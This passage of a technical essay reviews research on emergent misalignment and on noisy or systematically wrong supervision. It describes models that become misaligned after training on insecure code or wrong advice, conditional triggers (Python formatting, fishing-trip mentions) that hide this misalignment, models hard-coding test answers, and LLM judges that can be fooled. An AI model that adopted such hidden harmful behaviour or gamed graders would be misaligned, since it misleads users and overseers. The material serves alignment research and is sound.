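The same difference affects how to read the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes. If larger students do this because they know the right answers better, they should also copy fewer mistakes from human overseers. If they do it because a small model's mistakes are unfamiliar to them, the trend could reverse with human overseers, since a larger model is probably better at predicting people. The experiment that put the overseer's opinion in the question suggests how bad the result could be, though it is an extreme case because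 a student would normally have to infer that opinion.

Knowledge from pretraining could make the results look better in another way. The web contains many human discussions of questions like those in the language datasets, so a large model may need only a hint to answer them well. An ability that no person has ever demonstrated might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its students had never trained on labelled images and still recovered about half of the gap. But the task was to recognise ordinary objects, which people can also do.

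On the preference task, the "correct" labels were human judgements. A student with a PGR of 100% would have matched the model trained on those judgements, including any biases the raters shared. The low scores on this task show that a small model is a poor substitute for human raters, but not whether a student would avoid the raters' own mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison by having third-grade children supervise a strong model. A useful version would use the children's labels and a small model's labels with the same error rate, then count how many mistakes the strong model copies from each. If it copied more from the children, especially misconceptions common at that age, experiments with small models would understate the risk from human overseers.

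## When wrong demonstrations change more than the answers

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming answers with security holes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples were all about code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" roughly means harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

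### Insecure code and two controls

The training set contained 6,000 coding requests. Each answer had a vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another model grade the answers. About 20% were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate purpose explains the insecure answer without any malicious intent.

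The second control can still produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with the newer GPT-4.1, which again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added wording about a class and "legitimate purposes" to the questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

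### Wrong advice in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

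Misalignment appeared after training on every set of wrong answers but on none of the correct sets. The rates were similar across subjects and higher than after training on insecure code. One model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, partly because the grading excluded absurd replies, which models trained on obvious errors gave more often.

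Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned, even though a numerical reward contains far less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Other groups have found the effect in smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters, with 99% of its answers still coherent. Turner's datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used the same kinds of advice on Qwen2.5 models and reports misalignment rates of 21.7% for medical advice, 13.9% for financial advice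 and 6.4% for sports advice. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the three, so more blatant harm does not always produce more misalignment.

Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to models that reason before answering, and found that the written reasoning sometimes reveals the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on the subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers from Chua and colleagues. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same subjects.

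However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned their training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

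### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding answers to cause even a mild effect. They warn that these figures are not safe limits, since other kinds of poisoned data have changed models in much smaller proportions.

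A low rate on standard questions can also mislead. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested each model twice. The second time, they told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
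| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations had mostly confined the bad behaviour to prompts that looked like code. Some misalignment remained under the Python format even when insecure code was only 5% of the data. Ordinary chat may also have confined misalignment to certain prompts in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where it made up half of the training data and only one of six models trained on Turner's bad advice became significantly misaligned.

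Another of their datasets resembles the no-carry tutor's work, because the mistake can be predicted from the problem. It consisted of recipes that contained poison whenever the dish contained fish. When trained on a version with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o had learned when to be harmful, but its harmful answers extended well beyond recipes.

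The share of bad data is also a crude measure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some bad examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model.

Training on good data can reverse much of the effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each, reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, Dubiński and colleagues still found a rate of 0.41% under the Python format, which is very low but about ten times the rate without the format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated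 cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### What kind of author would write this?

The leading explanation is that the student learns what kind of author would write such answers. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people and fictional characters, and predicting it well requires inferring something about who is writing. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could teach the student each answer separately, or it could lower the loss on all of them at once by making the student write more like someone careless or malicious. The student would then answer other questions badly too, as such a person would.

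A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 10% of answers and a malicious one in 90%. An ideal reader starts by believing that the author is 10,000 times more likely to be well-meaning than malicious. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 9, so after five of them the author is more likely to be malicious, by about 6 to 1. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, and the odds would not change.

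Secure answers push the odds the other way. If h is the well-meaning author's rate of bad answers and m the malicious author's, the two pushes balance when the share of bad answers is

s = ln((1 − h)/(1 − m)) / [ln((1 − h)/(1 − m)) + ln(m/h)]

With m at 0.9, the balance point is 34% if well-meaning authors give bad answers 1% of the time, and 64% if they do so 30% of the time. When honest mistakes are more common, it takes a larger share of bad answers to suggest malice. This may be one reason insecure code needed a larger share than harmful health advice, though Wang and colleagues produced the two datasets in different ways and real training does not follow ideal reasoning.

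The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break this activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They identified features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the largest effect. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

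Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the test questions showed no misalignment at that level. Some of the reasoning models named a persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of their fine-tuning had, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can extract the relevant pattern of activity before any bad fine-tuning, which supports the idea that training draws on something already in the model.

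### Doubts about the persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that how maliciously a trained model answers depends heavily on the question, whereas replacing one persona with another should change its answers everywhere. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training data. The closer the question was, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that they had only prompted to act out an evil persona showed no such pattern.

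Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Medical and financial advice caused similar internal changes (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction), but the changes caused by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil persona takes over the whole model. They fit better with the idea that the student infers different authors for different contexts, as the fish recipes suggest, although this version of the theory makes weaker predictions.

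Models' descriptions of themselves are also inconsistent. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful, and that retraining on good data largely reverses this. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some models give harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

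In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. If the student model is inferring what kind of author wrote the demonstrations, it seems to rely on what such authors are usually like in its pretraining text, and not only on whether the answers do harm.

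### Wrong maths, deliberate and honest

Training on wrong-answer traces in maths often improves a student, but wrong maths answers can also cause misalignment. Maths was one of the eight subjects Wang and colleagues tested, and its wrong answers caused about as much misalignment as those in the other subjects. GPT-4o wrote these answers under instructions to make them wrong.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) varied how wrong the maths was. They told a model to solve school maths problems in a few short lines, make one natural-looking mistake, carry it through and state the resulting wrong answer. They then had the model rewrite each solution three times, making it worse each time, and sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. They left the instructions out of the training data.

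One problem was to find 90% of a maximum reward that was half of 240, so the right answer was 108. A mildly wrong demonstration correctly set up 120 × 0.90 but gave 110. A severely wrong one changed 90% to 10% and "half" to "double", and ended with 240.

After training on the mildest level, 4% of Qwen3.6-27B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most severe, which caused little loss of general ability. Trivia, cooking and sports showed the same trend. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had more strongly preferred the correct answer to the kind of wrong answer used in training. The trained models gave wrong answers to open questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

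Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true is the cause. If so, students more capable than their overseers could be especially at risk, because they can recognise more of the mistakes they are trained to copy. The author explanation also fits the results. An honest solver might write 110 for 108, but hardly anyone trying to solve the problem would turn "half" into "double" and 90% into 10%. In these data, the answers the student had most reason to reject also looked the least like honest attempts.

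In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 12 false claims about recent events, using two sets of answers for each. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, and models trained on it also came closer to representing the claim as true. This does not fully separate the two explanations, because an author who sincerely believes a false claim is also more innocent than one who is lying.

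The closest test of honest mistakes is in an appendix by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. People had written these answers without being told to make them wrong. The resulting models that still wrote coherently gave fewer than 1% misaligned answers, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Fine-tuning on good human answers had much the same effect.

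This is encouraging, but the test was weak. Training on human text, good or bad, made the models incoherent within 5 to 10 steps, so the models that were still coherent may have learned very little from the mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style caused the incoherence, since light rewriting by GPT-4o reduced it. They do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

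The experiments on wrong-answer traces by Chandra, Yuan, Tian and their colleagues measured only problem-solving. Nobody appears to have trained a capable student on a weaker model's honest failures and then tested how it behaves on unrelated questions. A good experiment would compare those traces with deliberately wrong ones that address the same problems and reach the same wrong answers. Only the deliberately wrong traces should do much harm if the harm depends on the author's intent, but both kinds should if it depends on the student disbelieving the answers.

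### Accounting for the error in the prompt

Inoculation prompting can test the author explanation. Before training, researchers add to each demonstration an instruction that requests or describes the bad behaviour. After training, they use the model without that instruction. If the prompt already explains a bad answer, the answer gives the student less evidence of a bad author.

Training also has less to change, because a token the student already expects gets a weaker push. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.6, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.4. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that a less surprising trait puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

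Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment (insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes) almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The wording had to be relevant. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them failed.

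Tan and colleagues also tested whether the prompt works through what the model has already learned. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capital letters. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" reduced how much Spanish the model learned by about as much as an explicit instruction about Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

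In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can still learn a useful skill this way. They trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

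Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The exception was Qwen-2-7B. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the behaviour before training. So making the bad answers more likely in advance can't fully explain why inoculation works.

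The method is also fragile. In the flattery experiment, Wichers and colleagues lost much of the benefit when they changed one word of the prompt, telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution was right. Longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to. Whoever writes the prompt must also know what the bad behaviour is, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the mistakes.

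A more serious side effect is that a cue in the prompt can still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and it later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate reached 31% under some prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant with an invented "quarantine" token, and mentioning quarantine raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such triggers by mixing prompts in training, including some that negate the instruction. Without the negating prompts, the model showed more of the bad behaviour.

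So the student may learn to associate the bad behaviour with certain prompts, whether or not it infers anything about an author. The placebo results show that the meaning of the prompt matters, but they don't show which of these accounts is right.

Including written reasoning in the demonstrations seems to reduce misalignment on other questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers from another model, with a prompt that described giving wrong answers as a game. When they tested it with the same prompt, 18.4% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training data included the other model's reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. But it was also lower, at 6.3%, when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so much of the drop may have come from something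 other than the explanation.

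## Telling the two kinds of mistake apart, and correcting for each

Many of the mistakes researchers have measured in real overseers are at least partly predictable. This limits the simplest remedy, collecting several labels for each problem and keeping the most common one. Removing predictable mistakes requires a source of information that doesn't have the same mistakes.

### What real overseers get wrong

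RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each labelled as one of 16 kinds of document. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a two-year review in which seven student volunteers checked every label against written criteria. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the pages the reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% went to "memo". Anyone who knew this could predict many of the mistakes by looking at the page.

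Wrong labels are also common in data for language models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found enough of them in popular tests to hide models' real failures, and revised fifteen of these tests. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that people translated into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They describe such mistakes as systematic, but with only one answer per question, we can't tell whether a second person would have made the same mistake.

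The cause of a mistake can help show whether it is systematic or random. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answer keys to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from earlier datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer. A mechanical rule goes wrong in the same way every time. Errors on ambiguous questions are probably closer to random, because two careful people could answer the same question differently.

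Automatic tests repeat the same mistakes every time they run. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

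In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so every solution that uses a different name fails. Three experts had approved each task before the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement, are also broken. Some of those tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

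*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare a maths answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, and some can be led to approve a reply containing only a colon. These mistakes can be predicted from the student's answer, not from the problem, so a student can learn to trigger them.

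People who compare chatbot answers have predictable weaknesses too. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the gain in reward from training on such comparisons came from longer answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A student has the information it needs to learn both habits, because it can see an answer's length and users often state their opinion in the question.

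### Models that make the same mistakes

Using several models as overseers would help if they went wrong on different questions, or at least gave different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

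Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Shared mistakes are a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues show that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

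Models' mistakes can overlap so much that a majority vote does worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but one couldn't tell from the votes which model it was.

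Some of this agreement could occur because the models are right and the answer key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked 998 cases from tests of cybersecurity knowledge in which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. The key was wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. So in these tests, shared mistakes explain more of the agreement than wrong keys do.

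### What a majority vote can remove

Take five people who answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8%. Now give all five the same bias, which makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90%, let them err independently 11.1% of the time, so that each person's overall error rate is still 20%.

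| Number of labellers | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, shared bias on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

With a shared bias, the error rate never falls below 10%, however many people vote. A single labeller's accuracy doesn't reveal which column applies.

Keeping only the unanimous answers raises the error rate to 17%, from 11% for all majority answers. All five agree on the wrong answer to every question affected by the bias, but they agree on only 55% of the other questions (0.889 to the power of 5), so 10 of every 60 unanimous answers are wrong. When the five disagree, the majority answer is wrong only 2.6% of the time.

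Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. By a standard formula, n measurements with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For nine judges to be equivalent to two independent ones, r would have to be about 0.44.

### Diagnosing an overseer

Four tests can help to tell random mistakes from systematic ones, and they work best in combination.

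Asking one overseer the same question several times separates its slips from its fixed beliefs. If the overseer is a model, the repeats have to use sampling, not greedy decoding. Asking several overseers also reveals beliefs that only some of them hold, but not beliefs they all share.

Agreement alone can make labellers look more accurate than they are. Two of the labellers with the shared bias would disagree on 17.8% of questions. Someone who assumed that their mistakes were independent would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.178 for the error rate e and get about 10%, half the true figure.

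**A small set checked by experts.** Correct answers to some of the questions would expose that error. If 50 of the no-carry tutor's problems were chosen at random and checked with a calculator, about five would have a carry into the hundreds. The tutor would have gotten those five wrong and the other 45 right. A careless tutor who made five mistakes among the 50 would have about a 1 in 2.1 million chance of making them on exactly those five problems. So 50 checks are enough if someone thinks to sort the problems by carries.

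Finding rarer patterns requires checking more problems. A sample needs about 149 problems to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 2% of problems. Larson and Leach earlier estimated the error rate in RVL-CDIP from 16,000 labels, and their full review of the training pages raised that estimate by less than a percentage point. But the full review revealed patterns that the sample had not, such as press releases that appear under two different labels.

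**Developers can train a classifier to predict where the overseer is wrong, even when nobody knows what pattern to look for.** They train it on part of the checked set and test it on the rest. Among the tenth of test problems that it rates most likely to be answered wrongly, about 10% of the careless tutor's answers will be wrong, but up to 100% of the no-carry tutor's. If the classifier can't predict the mistakes, they may still follow a pattern that it missed because it had too few examples or lacked the relevant feature.

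Training such a detector without outside answers works much less well. Confident learning, a common method, trains a model on the labels under suspicion and flags those the model gives a low probability. Larson and Leach tried it with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages of RVL-CDIP. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels they had judged wrong or doubtful in their review, and the model with the highest accuracy on the original labels found the fewest. Mislabelled letters were so common that the models had learned to mislabel them in the same way.

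*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports better results with a statistical method from educational testing. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer key, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. But the method depends on how models behave, and the cybersecurity tests show that models can agree with one another and still be wrong.

**The student's agreement with known mistakes.** In the last test, developers give the trained student new problems that experts know the overseer gets wrong, and count how often it gives the overseer's particular wrong answer. An ideal student of the careless tutor would almost never do so, while a student of the no-carry tutor nearly always would. Developers also need the same count from the model before training, because many models share mistakes they didn't learn from each other.

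Training on RVL-CDIP produced a bad result for pages that contain only a notice that the image is unavailable. Most of these pages are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called all 54 such pages in the test set advertisements, including 11 that had another label.

The highest reported accuracy on the benchmark, 98.8%, supports the same conclusion. At that accuracy, the model disagrees with at most 480 of the 40,000 test labels. But the reviewers found a better label for 1,166 of the test pages, so the model must have reproduced at least 59% of the mistaken labels. It may have memorized some of them, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

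### Filtering by the final answer

The remedies in the table all change the training data or the loss. Most can correct for random mistakes, but they have different requirements for correcting systematic ones.

| Remedy | What it needs | When systematic mistakes survive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several labels per problem | When most labellers share them |
| Filtering by final answer | An answer key or test | When the key or test shares them |
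| Loss correction | The rate of each kind of mistake | When they depend on more than the right label |
| Replacing labels with the student's own answers | A student that tends toward the right answer | When the student shares them |
| Marking or contrasting wrong traces | Knowledge of which traces are wrong | When nobody has identified them |
| Showing an error and its correction | The right step as well as the wrong one | When nobody can supply the right step |

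Filtering means discarding every trace whose conclusion fails a check. It removes both kinds of mistake as long as they change the conclusion and the check is sound, but it can't remove bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 40% + 60%/4 = 55% right, so 27% of the traces that pass the filter end in a lucky guess.

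A filter also removes hard problems, as in the experiments on wrong-answer traces. Suppose half of the problems are easy and the overseer solves them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it solves them 10% of the time. One attempt at each then leaves nine easy demonstrations for every hard one. More attempts per problem would recover many of the hard ones, but extra attempts at problems that are beyond the overseer produce only more lucky answers.

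The check can be wrong too. If the no-carry tutor wrote the answer key, the filter would keep every solution that drops a carry and discard every correct solution to problems that need one. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four versions of widely used checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A filter built on the strictest version would select solutions partly by their notation.

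A newer method, TinyV, uses a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. In reinforcement learning, it improved students by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

### Correcting the loss

If developers know how often an overseer confuses each label with the others, they can keep every example and adjust the loss. They could do this for the earlier clerk, who labels 60% of wolves "dog" and 10% of dogs "wolf", and whose student calls every animal a dog.

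Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a corrected loss for two classes. Let ρ_w be the share of wolves that the clerk labels "dog" and ρ_d the share of dogs labelled "wolf". Let ℓ(wolf) be the student's ordinary loss if the right label is "wolf", and ℓ(dog) its loss if the right label is "dog". Then

corrected loss for the label "wolf" = [(1 − ρ_d) ℓ(wolf) − ρ_w ℓ(dog)] / (1 − ρ_w − ρ_d)

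corrected loss for the label "dog" = [(1 − ρ_w) ℓ(dog) − ρ_d ℓ(wolf)] / (1 − ρ_w − ρ_d)

With ρ_w = 0.6 and ρ_d = 0.1, the first is 3ℓ(wolf) − 2ℓ(dog) and the second is 1.33ℓ(dog) − 0.33ℓ(wolf). A real wolf gets the label "wolf" 40% of the time and "dog" 60% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.4 × [3ℓ(wolf) − 2ℓ(dog)] + 0.6 × [1.33ℓ(dog) − 0.33ℓ(wolf)] = ℓ(wolf)

This is the loss with the right label, and the same calculation for a dog gives ℓ(dog). On average, the correction entirely removes the effect of the clerk's mistakes.

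This correction adds variation from one example to the next, because the weights are now as large as 3 and −2. The denominator, 0.3 here, is the rate at which wolves get the label "wolf" minus the rate at which dogs do. If the two error rates add up to 1, the denominator is zero, and the labels contain no information about the animal. When both error rates equal η, the denominator is 1 − 2η, the same quantity that determined how many records the customs official needed.

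Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this "backward" correction to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix, the table of the clerk's error rates. They also study a "forward" correction, which changes the student's prediction instead. If the student gives a photograph a probability p of showing a wolf, the chance that the clerk writes "wolf" is

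0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.3p

Training compares this figure with the clerk's labels. The clerk writes "wolf" for 40% of wolf photographs, which fits best when p is 1, and for 10% of dog photographs, which fits best when p is 0. The forward correction needs no matrix inverse and worked better in their experiments.

Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from "perfect examples", such as a photograph that certainly shows a wolf. If a network trained on the clerk's labels gives that photograph a 60% probability of being labelled "dog", the estimate of ρ_w is 0.6. In their experiments, estimating the matrix was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

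Both corrections assume that every wolf has the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose instead that 60% of wolves are white, and that the clerk labels every white wolf "dog" but gets everything else right. The average rates are ρ_w = 0.6 and ρ_d = 0, so the forward correction compares 0.4p with the clerk's labels. The clerk never writes "wolf" for a white wolf, so the best fit for white wolves is p = 0. The student still learns that white wolves are dogs, even though the developers gave it the true average rates. The perfect example no longer helps either, because a white wolf gives an estimate of ρ_w = 1 and a grey wolf gives an estimate of ρ_w = 0.

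### Loss correction in reinforcement learning

Recent work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the average reward is 0.9 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, which mainly slows learning.

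*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a small calibration set to estimate one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, then adjusts the rewards accordingly. On a set of programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

Zhu and Kang tested a forward correction on mistakes that depend on the question. They used an existing dataset of maths problems whose reference answers were a model's own wrong answers. After rechecking, they removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right. A model trained on the remaining data with reinforcement learning had an accuracy 9 points lower on the MATH-500 test than one trained on correct answers.

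With half of the answers wrong, the correction brought no consistent improvement, even when given the true error rates. Neither did four other modified training methods, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct data. The human mistakes in BIRD had a similar effect. Models trained on the 600 original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the same examples with the mistakes fixed, and the correction did not reliably narrow the gap.

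*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings test performance stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Some Qwen models tolerated 70%. The two studies may conflict less than they seem, because Zhu and Kang also found a loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. Some of the replacements may also have been correct, because if the original reference answer was wrong, the model's most frequent "wrong" answer is the one most likely to be right.

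### Letting the student relabel the data

A capable student may be right where its labels are wrong. The confidence loss uses this by training a student partly on its own answers, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by replacing the labels. The paper reports that early in reinforcement learning, a model's accuracy improves about as fast on problems with wrong labels as on those with correct labels, apparently because what it learns from the correctly labeled problems carries over.

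Their method has the model attempt each problem several times in every pass through the data and records its most common answer. That answer replaces the label if it meets two conditions:

- its share of the attempts has been rising;
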